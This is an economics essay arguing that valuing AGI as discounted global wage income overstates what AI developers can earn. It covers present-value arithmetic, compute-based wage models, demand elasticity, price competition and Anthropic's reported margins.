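# Why valuing AGI as discounted global labour income misleads investment and safety decisions

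## What it means to value AGI by the wages it could replace

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically valuable work that people do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, are among the companies building increasingly capable systems towards AGI. Anthropic alone has committed to $637 billion of computing, according to an investor quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). The people funding this work, and the executives who decide how fast to go, need some idea of what achieving AGI would be worth.

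One popular way to value AGI is a labour-replacement valuation, which treats the wages AGI could replace as income to its owner. Employers pay workers tens of trillions of dollars a year. If AGI could do that work, perhaps its owner could collect that money every year instead. The valuation adds up this income over future years, discounting later years more heavily, to get AGI's present value. The arithmetic is sound, but the wages employers stop paying won't necessarily become income for an AI company.

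### From a yearly wage bill to a value today

World output is about $120 trillion a year, a World Bank figure that Nolan quotes in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (2026), and workers receive roughly half of it. If AI could do half of all paid work, measured by what the work pays, the wages it could replace would come to about $30 trillion a year. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive who now studies the economics of AI at Stanford, estimates in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026) that white-collar wages alone are also about $30 trillion a year worldwide, including some $9 trillion in the United States.

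To put a value on a flow of $30 trillion a year, investors calculate its present value, which is what that future stream of money is worth today. A dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now because a dollar now can earn a return in the meantime and next year's dollar may never come. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which an investor marks down future money for those two reasons. At 5 percent, $105 a year from now is worth $100 today.

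Now suppose that the first $30 trillion arrives in a year's time, that the amount then grows by 2 percent a year forever, and that the discount rate is 5 percent. These are round, illustrative numbers and nobody's forecast. The first payment is worth 30/1.05, or about $28.6 trillion today. The second is $30.6 trillion, but it is two years off, so it is worth about $27.8 trillion. Each later payment is worth about 97 percent of the one before it (1.02 divided by 1.05), and a series that shrinks at a constant rate has a finite sum even if it never ends. Here the sum is

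30 / (0.05 − 0.02) = 1,000 trillion dollars.

In general, with total yearly wages W, a replaceable fraction s, a growth rate g and a discount rate r, the formula is

value today = s × W / (r − g).

A thousand trillion dollars is more than eight years of world output. Only about a quarter of that total comes from the first ten years, and half comes from payments more than 24 years away. The total is also sensitive to the discount rate, falling to $500 trillion at 8 percent and rising to $1,500 trillion at 4 percent. If growth caught up with the discount rate, the sum would be infinite, which is a problem because people apply the formula to a technology they expect to speed up growth.

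### Revenue, profit and who gets the benefit

Even if employers paid AI companies the full $30 trillion they used to pay staff, that money would only be revenue. Whether a project is worth doing depends on its economic profit, which is the revenue left after all costs, including a normal return on capital. Suppose a developer has $100 billion of annual sales and $70 billion of running costs, and its investors have put $200 billion into data centres. An accountant would report a profit of $30 billion. But the investors could have earned 10 percent a year, or $20 billion, on their money elsewhere, so the economic profit is $10 billion.

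The private value of AI, meaning the gain to one party (here the developer and its shareholders), can also differ greatly from its social value, meaning the total gains to everyone affected minus any losses. Suppose a firm pays a clerk $50,000 a year to keep its books. An AI system takes over the job for a fee of $5,000, and running the system costs the developer $4,000. The developer makes $1,000, and the firm saves $45,000, some of which it may pass on to its customers. If the clerk finds equally good work elsewhere, society gains $46,000, of which the developer receives about a fiftieth. If the clerk never works again and gets nothing out of the free time, the clerk loses $50,000 and society is $4,000 worse off, because it has the same books as before but must also cover the cost of running the system.

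A labour-replacement valuation would count only the $50,000 wage, which matches neither the private gain nor the social gain. The developer's $1,000 gain depends on the fee and the running costs, while the social gain depends mostly on what the clerk does next.

A company can consider both kinds of value. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its public share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public mission. But people who buy the shares receive only the private value.

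### Who reasons this way, and how closely

The clearest signs of the method are in what companies tell investors before going public. They usually present a total addressable market (TAM), which is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won every sale in the market it names. TAM is therefore an upper limit on one year's sales, not a forecast or a present value.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic expected to show investors a market of more than $30 trillion. Unnamed sources told the Journal that the company had looked at the full scope of work AI models could complete. Dina (2026) points out in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that this framing counts human labour rather than software spending, which is why the number is so large. Alex Brunicki, a venture capitalist, explained to Nolan that if a product does a job from end to end,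 its market is essentially the labour market for that job. The figure is second-hand, from sources describing a planned pitch two months before Anthropic filed its public prospectus. Their account is good evidence of how the company was thinking of presenting itself, but weaker evidence of any figure it would formally commit to.

In the May 2026 filing for its share sale, SpaceX claimed "the largest actionable total addressable market in human history", $28.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). AI makes up $26.5 trillion of this, including $22.7 trillion for enterprise applications. Graylin argues that, because the world market for IT and software is only $5 trillion to $6 trillion, the rest of the $22.7 trillion must be wages that SpaceX expects AI to replace. *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, a line-by-line analysis of the filing in the newsletter capefearadvisors, instead traces the $22.7 trillion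 to a measurement of the global digital economy. It also found that SpaceX attached no year to its total, which mixes present-day measurements with projections for 2030. Although the figure is large enough to need wages behind it, the filing doesn't calculate it from wages, so SpaceX is a weaker example of wage-counting than Graylin suggests.

In a June 2026 interview, published by excessreturnspod as *Full Transcript*, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, said that the best case for AI, which he put at a $10 trillion market, "will happen if it replaces people". He said the market is much smaller if AI is only a tool. He suggested that a meaningful estimate of the total addressable market could start from the combined salaries of all white-collar workers, with the replacement of every one of them as the "limiting case". He called the stories behind markets of $10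 trillion to $25 trillion terrifying for everyone else, because half of white-collar workers would lose their jobs if the stories came true, and he asked who would then have the income to buy the products.

Damodaran uses wages to set an upper limit on the market, and his own estimates are much lower. Roger Montgomery's *A value investor's framework for AI* gives his later estimates as under $1 trillion if AI remains a basic productivity tool in a few industries, and over $10 trillion if it replaces workers broadly across the world. In his August 2026 slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran dismisses a $22 trillion market for AI as "fiction". The asset manager PIMCO is similarly careful. It uses wages to check a revenue forecast, which is a much better use for them than setting AGI's value. PIMCO imagined 4.9 billion monthly users who each bring in $20 a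 month, or about $1.2 trillion a year. If saved labour were AI's only benefit, labour's share of American national income would have to fall by four percentage points to pay for this.

None of these people multiplies a TAM into a thousand trillion dollars, and no company in this group has published such a sum. There is little evidence that anyone believes the full version. Graylin, who is arguing against the idea, writes that many heads of AI labs and their investors expect the first lab to reach AGI to collect roughly the whole value of white-collar labour, but that most of them say so only in private. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) reports that the stock market could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. That is 0.2 percent of the illustrative total, so buyers at that price would hardly be paying for the world's wages. Brunicki expects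 professional investors to treat the $30 trillion as a kind of mission statement and build their own cash-flow models, while small investors are more likely to take it at face value.

Someone who expects one company to win only a small share of the $1,000 trillion can still arrive at a huge figure if they don't question the total. One percent of it is $10 trillion, five times that possible price for Anthropic. As Graylin describes the reasoning, spending a few hundred billion dollars looks like a "no-brainer" when the prize is this large.

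In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated a present value for human-level AI based on higher living standards rather than wages. He imagined AI raising everyone on Earth to a standard of living that people in a rich country would consider respectable, which would increase world output from $76 trillion a year to about $750 trillion. At a discount rate of 5 percent and with no further growth, the extra $674 trillion a year has a present value of roughly $13,500 trillion. Russell offered this as a very crude figure for what human-level AI might be worth to humanity. It is a social value, which billions of people would receive as better food, housing, schooling and so on, and the calculation doesn't estimate what a developer could charge.

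Yearly markets and present values are easy to confuse because both are given in trillions. Nolan compares Anthropic's $30 trillion with American GDP, which is fair because both are yearly amounts, but also with the American stock market, whose worth is a present value. The $30 trillion is about 40 percent of that worth. If it were yearly income that belonged to somebody, the example's formula would value it at about thirteen American stock markets.

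| Figure | What it measures | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reported market: over $30 trillion | The work that AI models could do | Yearly |
| SpaceX's market: $28.5 trillion | Possible sales in space, connectivity and AI, outside China and Russia | Yearly, with no year attached |
| Damodaran's range: under $1 trillion to over $10 trillion | Possible sales of AI products and services | Yearly |
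| Anthropic's possible stock-market value: over $2 trillion | One company's future profits | Present value |
| The illustrative example: $1,000 trillion | Replaceable wages, growing forever | Present value |
| Russell's estimate: about $13,500 trillion | Higher living standards worldwide | Present value |

### What the method gets right

Counting wages is still a reasonable approach, because the usual measures of the market are too narrow. Businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software, according to a figure Fried takes from the technology analyst Ben Bajarin. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had $2.4 trillion of revenue last year, according to Dina. An investor who capped the market for AI at either number would be assuming that it competes only with other software. A system that drafts contracts or writes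 and tests code also competes for the much larger budget for lawyers and programmers. Anthropic's prospectus, as Reuters describes it, contains a bet that AI will change the economy more than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did. Anyone who takes that bet even half seriously should want to know how much work is at stake, and the wage bill is a decent first measure of it. Even Damodaran, who has no patience for the giant TAMs, says in the same interview that AI is real and is going to be huge.

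AGI could also create more value than today's wage bill, which covers only the work people do now, at current prices. Much useful work is too expensive to do, such as private tuition for every child who is struggling at school, and cheap machine labour would make some of it worth doing. Research is a stronger example, because the salaries of the scientists who find a drug bear no relation to what it is worth to the patients who take it. If AGI made many such discoveries, the wages it replaced would greatly understate the benefit. Russell's total is more than thirteen times the one in the example because it counts a world that produces much more, instead of the same work under new ownership.

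This is a good argument about social value, and it may well be right, but the formula skips three steps needed to estimate what a company is worth. The first is to estimate the price of AI work, which may be far below the wage it replaces. An employer who used to pay a clerk $50,000 will not pay an AI company $50,000 if a competitor offers the same work for $5,000. The second is to estimate how much of customers' spending on AI a single developer keeps after losing sales to rivals and paying its suppliers. The third is to adjust the discount rate for risk. The formula uses a flat 5 percent rate and assumes the first payment comes next year, so it ignores uncertainty about when AGI will arrive and whether its owner will get paid. It also ignores the possibility that an extra dollar will matter much less to investors in a world that AGI has already made rich.

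## From wages replaced to money paid for AI

A wage bill is a price multiplied by a quantity. The $30 trillion in the running example is what employers pay today for about half of the world's work. Wages depend a good deal on scarcity, because each hour of work takes an hour of someone's time and only so many people can draft a contract or rewire a house. An AI system that can do the same work can run in as many copies as the available chips allow, so the price of an hour's work falls and employers buy more hours. Their total spending could be well below the old wage bill or well above it.

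AI prices have already fallen a long way. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the price of a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best in 2023, fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of its new model, by roughly 80 percent three weeks after launch. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions both better efficiency and pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* describes engineering work that lowered the cost of serving the model by 20 percent and made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Even if those gains add up, they come to about 30 percent, so much of the cut must have come from other savings or from OpenAI's margin, and customers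 benefited in either case.

### What work is worth once computers can do all of it

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages end up if this process runs its course. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. His model has two scarce inputs, people and compute, which is the economy's stock of computing capacity (including, where the work is physical, the energy to run machines). For each kind of work, the amount that gets done is

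X = L + Q / α,

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to that work, and α is the compute needed to reproduce one unit of human labour. Restrepo treats AGI as a recipe for turning compute into work. Once the recipe exists, α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be so large that using a computer isn't worth it. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

He then divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food, logistics and science. Unless people and machines do more and more of it, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, and its price stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

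Suppose that only people repaired power lines, and that this was a bottleneck. As growing compute expanded the rest of the economy, an extra hour of repairs would become more and more valuable, until it was worth spending whatever compute a machine needed to do it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck, so computers eventually work on all of them, with or without people alongside. After that, an hour of human work is worth only the compute it saves:

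wage = A × compute needed to reproduce the work,

where A is what one unit of compute adds to output, and therefore its rental price. If the compute that reproduces an accountant's hour rents for $3, nobody will pay an accountant more than $3 for it. People who do the remaining supplementary work earn less than the cost of automating it, because otherwise it would pay to use computers there too.

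Wages therefore have a ceiling while compute does not, so labour's share of income falls towards zero in the distant future. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and the most that the economy might eventually build at 10^54, which would make the contribution of eight billion brains negligible. But his figure for all of today's computers, based on a 2023 estimate, is 10^21. Even using the lowest estimate for the brain, compute would have to grow about 8,000-fold to match the world's people.

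Labour's share of income can shrink towards zero without pay falling. Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always produce things the old way, without AI. If an efficient economy keeps them in their current work instead, that work must be worth at least as much. This holds only if people and compute are the only scarce inputs. Workers producing things without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with AI systems for both. Barnett (2025) raises this concern in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. Restrepo answers that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still rise.

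In Restrepo's model, the income that compute earns can grow far beyond today's wage bill, which lends some support to a giant valuation. But payments to workers and to owners of compute use up the whole of output, so the inventor of AGI earns nothing for inventing it. This follows from the model's assumption of competitive markets, in which anyone with chips can use the recipe for AGI. A developer that kept its recipe secret could charge more for as long as its rivals had nothing similar.

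### Who owns the compute

Compute requires chips, buildings, electricity and land with a grid connection. Whichever of these is hardest to expand will have the highest price. Barnett points out that the world's computing capacity doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. If chip factories can expand faster than power supplies, a large part of what customers pay for AI work will go to the owners of power stations and of sites already connected to the grid. He expects land and energy to be the limit in the long run, because investment can't create more of them.

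AI developers own some of this bundle and rent the rest. Google trains models and also runs a cloud business, so it would earn income from both. Anthropic, by contrast, has committed to pay suppliers $637 billion for computing. Governments may also take a share. Restrepo raises the possibility of treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely.

How much AI work sells for during the transition depends on what is holding automation back. If the recipe exists but compute is scarce, firms automate a job only once the cost of the compute has fallen to the wage. AI work then sells for roughly what the worker earned, as a labour-replacement valuation assumes, although the owners of the scarce compute collect the money. If compute is plentiful but the recipe is missing, the cost of the compute may be far below the wage when the recipe arrives, and the price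 of the work drops at once. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), commenting on the model in *Discussion*, single out this difference between smooth and abrupt adjustment as one of the model's important extensions.

### Revenue when AI work costs a fifth of the wage

Suppose that AI work settles at one fifth of the wage it replaces. Revenue then depends on how much more work employers buy at the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If e is the same at every price, cutting the price to a fifth multiplies the quantity by 5^e. Each unit brings in a fifth as much money, so revenue changes by a factor of

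5^e / 5 = 5^(e − 1).

| Elasticity e | Work bought, compared with today | Revenue a year | Buyers' gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | $13.4 trillion | $33 trillion |
| 1 | 5 times | $30 trillion | $48 trillion |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times | $67 trillion | $74 trillion |

The last column is the benefit that buyers get from the lower price, beyond what they pay, and none of it is income for an AI company. It is larger than the revenue in every row. Each figure includes $24 trillion that employers save on work they were already buying, money that used to go to workers. The rest comes from work that was too expensive before. Employers receive these gains first, but competition between them passes much of the benefit on to consumers as lower prices.

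The elasticity matters even more if AI gets cheaper still. At one hundredth of the wage, revenue would be $3 trillion with an elasticity of 0.5 and $300 trillion with an elasticity of 1.5. Even $67 trillion is more than half of today's world output, so customers could pay that much only if AI had made the world much richer. An investor who counts on a high elasticity is therefore also counting on very fast growth.

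Demand for some kinds of work has an obvious limit. A company needs one set of accounts a year, and it wouldn't order five if bookkeeping became five times cheaper. There is no such obvious limit for software, research or private tuition. Demand also responds little to price when the work is a small part of something expensive. If design makes up 10 percent of the price of a house and its cost falls to a fifth, the house becomes only 8 percent cheaper. Even if that sells 9 percent more houses, builders' total spending on design falls by almost 80 percent, and the elasticity of demand for design is only about 0.05. Demand usually responds more over several years than over a few weeks, since businesses need time to find uses for cheap work and to reorganise around it.

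### Measured demand for AI services

Demirer and colleagues come closest to measuring directly how demand for AI responds to price. They used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to hundreds of models, and measured demand in tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies bill for. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which can make customers look indifferent to price, so the researchers compared companies selling the same open-weight model on the same day. The estimated price elasticity of demand was 0.55 when they ignored differences between models, 1.08 when they compared sellers of the same model, and 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers.

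At an elasticity of 1.11, revenue in the example would be about $36 trillion. But that elasticity applies to one company's version of one model, and a seller that cuts its price takes many of its new customers from other sellers. Demand for AI as a whole must respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices probably don't raise total spending in the short run, but they leave open that the long run could be different, given how quickly AI use has grown as prices have fallen. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from the same marketplace, also describes overall demand as inelastic, but reports some evidence that very cheap models led people to use them for far more tasks.

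Last summer's price cuts were a rough experiment. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that use of Luna rose 13.8-fold after discounts that reached 90 percent, and that use of Terra, the mid-range version, rose 5.6-fold after discounts that reached 60 percent. These figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9, so spending on both models rose. However, about three quarters of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, and some of the rest came from other OpenAI models. Both models were also less than three weeks old when the discounts began, so their use would probably have grown anyway. OpenRouter earns a fee on the sales it handles, which gives it a reason to favour the view that price cuts increase spending, but its figures are better evidence that customers switch easily between models than that overall spending rises.

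The longer record looks much better for AI companies. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate that the price of AI on OpenRouter, adjusted for quality, falls by about 70 percent a year, while the marketplace's revenue grows about twelvefold over a typical year. The elasticity would be about 3 if lower prices had caused all of that growth, but this is much too high as an estimate of the effect of price alone. Models also became able to do things that no earlier model could do at any price, and many businesses were only just starting to use them. In addition, OpenRouter's customers are unusually sensitive to price, and its revenue has grown faster than that of the largest developers. Even so, the growth is hard to reconcile with a market that is running out of uses for AI.

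These figures mostly describe software developers buying tokens, and programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by use. None of the figures measures demand for AI that does a person's whole job. An elasticity of around 1 is therefore a reasonable starting point for the near future, but weak evidence about AGI.

### The case for very large output, and the limits on it

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked at OpenAI, argues for something much bigger in *Taking AGI Literally*. He treats AGI as more labour. He starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs, roughly the number of high-end AI chips he expects to exist in 2030, and assumes they double every year. He uses a standard formula in which output rises with labour to the power of 2/3, so doubling the labour force raises output by 59 percent (his draft gives a third, which is too low). Extra output also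 pays for more machinery, and AGI researchers speed up technical progress, so he expects output to soon be roughly doubling every year.

The same formula also implies a high elasticity. With everything else fixed, 125 times as much labour cuts the pay for each unit to a fifth, which is an elasticity of 3. World output would be 25 times as large, and the $30 trillion would become $750 trillion. So in a respectable economic model, the wage bill greatly understates what customers would pay. But the formula is hard to trust at this scale, because it assumes that 125 times as much labour could produce 25 times as much output with today's factories, farmland and power stations. Cunningham expects the machinery to multiply as well, and accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. The world workforce is about 3.5 billion, so his 100 million AGIs would have to double every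 year for about 12 years to supply 125 times as much labour.

Other forecasters expect far less. Cunningham cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts estimated that AI surpassing people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 would add only about 1.5 percent to GDP growth between 2025 and 2050, compared with slow AI progress. He finds that hard to reconcile with standard models, and it does look low for a world with so much extra labour.

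One reason for lower forecasts is that some tasks will still need people. As with the house, cheap AI work is worth less when it has to wait for expensive human work. Cunningham replies that if AI can't do part of the job, it isn't AGI yet. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, computers eventually work on every bottleneck, and whatever is left to people doesn't hold back growth. Both are right about AGI as they define it. But until AGI arrives, a company's revenue comes from systems that do only part of the work, and the house example describes those systems better.

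Customers may also prefer a human teacher or therapist even when a machine is just as good. Cunningham accepts that this could let workers keep some income, but doubts that it would limit output in the rest of the economy. Over the last 200 years, customers have mostly moved away from dealing with people in person, switching from local musicians to recordings and from furniture-makers to catalogues.

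Adoption could also be slow. Cunningham supposes that each year the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between what it produces and what AGI would allow it to produce. If potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times the starting level after five years, and 3.5 percent of the gap is then more than the economy's entire output at the start. Growth would be extraordinary despite the delay, but actual output would still be less than a tenth of potential, so customers would be paying for only a small part of the work that AGI could do. He argues similarly that regulation would have to become far stricter to hold back growth on that scale, while the rewards for evading it kept rising.

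A delay alone lowers a labour-replacement valuation less than might be expected. Losing all payments from the first ten years would reduce the running example's value by only about a quarter, or by about 44 percent at a discount rate of 8 percent.

The last limit is the one that worried Damodaran, the customers' own income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model how layoffs could shrink it. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less, and every firm in the sector loses sales. Take a $50,000 job and the illustrative ratios in their paper. AI does the job for $15,000, so the firm saves $35,000. Workers spend half of their income on the sector's products and recover 30 percent of the pay they lose, so the sector's sales fall by

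0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500.

If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automates the job bears only $1,750 of this loss. It would automate the job even if the ten firms' combined loss were larger than the saving. Each further job is harder to automate, so firms eventually stop. But with a very large number of competitors, they replace twice as many workers as would maximise their combined profits. No single firm gains by holding back, even if it understands this.

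AI companies benefit from this at first, because firms buy more AI than is in their joint interest. The harm comes later, as their customers' sales shrink and leave less money to pay for AI. As a remedy, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss each firm imposes on the others. In this example the tax would be $15,750 per job, more than the AI itself costs.

The severity of the problem depends on where the savings go. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spent at least half of the savings there, the loss in this example would disappear, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that owners spend enough in practice. They accept that when AI also raises output, falling prices let each dollar buy more, so the drop in money spending overstates the drop in consumption. And if Restrepo is right that total wages needn't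 fall, workers as a group would have as much to spend as before. The clearest sign of the trap would be falling profits in industries that were laying off many workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote in March 2026 that displacement had not yet been large or fast enough to produce it.

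## From AI revenue to the profit of one company

In the most cautious version of the running example, employers pay AI developers $13.4 trillion a year. This figure already reflects the low price, which is the customers' share of the benefit. Developers must pay for chips, power and research out of this revenue, and rival developers divide what is left. The amount left depends largely on how easily customers can switch between developers' AIs.

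### How rivals push the price down

The bookkeeping system in the earlier example costs its developer $4,000 a year to run and sells for $5,000. If a second developer has an identical system with the same running cost, it can win every customer by charging $4,900. The first developer would rather charge $4,800 than lose them all. Both have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the fee reaches $4,000, so two sellers are enough to bring the price down to the running cost.

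A fee of $4,000 covers running costs but not the cost of training the model. No company would pay for training if it expected a price war like this, so in the long run a few developers will likely remain, charging enough to recover their research spending plus a normal return. Such a company can look very profitable when only the cost of serving customers is counted, and still earn no economic profit.

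Limited capacity is one of several things that soften the competition. A developer with enough chips for half of the customers gains nothing by cutting its price to attract the rest, so prices can stay well above running costs while compute is scarce. Spare capacity could have the opposite effect. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent of its huge computing contracts by value. When a company owes rent on a data centre whether or not it uses it, serving one more customer costs very little, and the company will accept a low price rather than leave chips idle. If several developers overestimated demand at the same time, prices could fall below the full cost of the computing.

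Switching costs also help sellers. Companies that sell business software typically keep 20 to 30 percent of their revenue as operating profit, which *Unit economics vs. the singularity* attributes to the trouble and expense of changing supplier. AI developers have much less of this protection. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that 83 percent of the company's 2025 revenue came from usage-based billing, which lets customers cut back without waiting for a subscription to end. It also reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent). That growth mostly shows how quickly customers found uses for AI, and it doesn't show that they would stay with a worse model.

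Anthropic's revenue grew about 45 percent during the third quarter of 2026, slower than before. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes much of the slowdown to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Customers didn't desert Anthropic, but many were evidently comparing its models with competitors'.

Differences in quality can support a high price even when switching is easy. Suppose a cheap model makes a serious mistake in 6 of every 100 contracts it drafts, a better model does so in only 3, and each mistake costs a law firm $1,000 to fix. The better model saves the firm an average of $30 per contract, so until a rival matches its quality, its developer can charge up to $30 more per contract, even if both models cost pennies to run.

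Advantages from data and scale build more slowly. People who use an AI coding tool show its developer which answers worked, and the developer can train the next model on that feedback. Large developers also spread the cost of training over more customers. A $10 billion training bill comes to $100 per customer with 100 million customers, but $1,000 per customer with 10 million. Both advantages protect large developers from small ones, but not from other large developers.

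### What is left after paying the suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much of its revenue a leading AI developer keeps. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, Anthropic had $11.6 billion of revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute, so 48 percent of its revenue went to computing suppliers. That share was down from 160 percent in 2025, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic's operating profit for the quarter was $974 million, a margin of 8 percent.

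That was its first profitable quarter, but the company still made an operating loss of $693 million over the first half of the year. Its "adjusted" margin for the half-year was 10 percent, but that leaves out staff pay in shares, which is a real cost to shareholders because it dilutes their stakes. Early figures for the third quarter, which Mowshowitz takes from Bloomberg, gave an adjusted margin of 11 percent. The amended filing in November showed an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue. Fortune reported that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts.

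Economic profit is lower still. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it has used about $10 billion. A normal return of 10 percent a year on that $10 billion would be $250 million a quarter. Economic profit, which subtracts this return, was therefore about $700 million in the second quarter, or 6 percent of revenue, and negative in the third.

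These margins are net of the cost of developing future models, so Anthropic could earn more for a while by cutting its research. But it needs most of that research to stay in business. As *Unit economics vs. the singularity* points out, a developer that stopped training better models would soon lose its customers to competitors that caught up and undercut it.

A permanent economic profit margin of 10 percent for the whole industry is therefore fairly generous by today's standards. If four developers share the market equally, each one earns

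13.4 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.34 trillion dollars a year.

The company's yearly economic profit would be about five times Anthropic's current annual rate of sales, but only a little over 1 percent of the $30 trillion of wages at the start of the calculation.

### Graylin's case against a windfall

Graylin argued in June 2026 that the first company to reach AGI won't collect the white-collar wage bill. He expects rivals to catch up quickly and cheap, good-enough models to take most of the market. The benefits would go first to the firms that use AI and eventually to their customers. Developers would face training costs that rise with each generation while prices keep falling. He still expects several companies to do well, each with a share of a growing market.

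His most striking evidence is that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.87 per million output tokens for its V4 Pro model, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. But if these models were interchangeable, hardly anyone would pay 34 times as much for GPT-5.5. The price gap, alongside the fast growth in sales of premium models, suggests that many customers see a difference worth paying for. A lower token price also doesn't always make a finished job cheaper, because a weaker model may need more attempts and more checking.

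Graylin cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7 percent. How much that gap matters depends on the task. If one model gets each step of a task right 97 percent of the time and another 94.3 percent, their chances of completing 20 steps without a mistake are 54 percent and 31 percent.

Knowing how long a lead lasts is more useful for estimating profits. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* calculates from benchmark scores that, in early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. These figures support Graylin better than anything in his essay. If they hold up outside benchmarks, a developer with a new capability has roughly three to six months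 to charge a premium before customers can download something similar.

Graylin reports that six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter on 31 May 2026 were Chinese open-weight models. Usage is a poor guide to revenue, because a model sold at a thirtieth of the price needs thirty times the usage to bring in the same money. American developers could therefore keep most of the revenue even if they lost most of the usage. Graylin's explanation of why companies keep releasing free models is stronger. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads, and he argues that giving them away helps Chinese companies sell cloud services. A rival that earns its money elsewhere can keep offering its models for free.

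Graylin also draws on a study he co-wrote of 51 successful business deployments of AI. The median productivity gain was 71 percent where AI agents worked independently and passed difficult cases to people, and 30 percent where people had to approve the work. He concludes that the firms using AI keep these gains. The study makes this plausible, since the hardest part was usually reorganising the business, which customers have to do themselves. But productivity figures don't measure how the gains were divided between customers and AI developers, and a developer without close competitors could have charged more for its contribution.

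Graylin quotes forecasts that American growth would reach 3.5 to 5.3 percent a year if AI advanced rapidly, and wrongly says that none of them even doubles the trend. All of them more than double his 1.7 percent baseline. This mistake weakens his claim that AI's effect on output will be modest, but not his argument about who benefits. He also dismisses Anthropic's revenue as partly a frenzy of token use. Its growth since then has weakened that view so far, with annualised revenue rising from $44 billion when he wrote to about $68 billion by the third quarter.

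### If every AGI is the same

*AGI companies won't profit from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a harsher conclusion from a different starting point, recursive self-improvement. In this process, an AI system helps build a better version of itself, which is then better at building the next one. Developers have similar chips and train on similar data. If each one's AI keeps searching for the best software for those chips, they should all end up with systems that perform about equally well, wherever they started. Specialised products wouldn't help much, because any AGI could build those too. The developers would then be selling identical products, and competition would drive their profits to zero.

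The assumption about hardware is already doubtful, because Google designs its own AI chips and so can have lower costs than a developer that rents. According to the post, a company could profit from better hardware or exclusive data, but the profit would then come from those things and not from AGI. The post's analogy is Bloomberg, which profits from selling financial data to hedge funds that compete fiercely with each other. This distinction helps someone deciding what to invest in, but someone who already owns shares in Google has little reason to care which part of the company earns the money.

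The convergence could also take a long time. According to the post, a company that was the only seller of AGI for three to six months might plausibly make $500 billion in profit, roughly OpenAI's valuation when the post was written. In the running example, three months of sales at the full rate would be $3.4 trillion, so a 15 percent margin would be enough. However, customers would have to adopt AGI almost overnight, and most businesses would barely have signed a contract by the time competitors arrived.

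One reader replied that very rich investors might fund AGI even if others received nearly all of the benefit, because they gain little from more money but a great deal from living in a world with far better medicine and technology. This is a good explanation of why some people invest, though it doesn't apply to a pension fund, which needs financial returns. It also means that these investors' willingness to pay is weak evidence about future profits.

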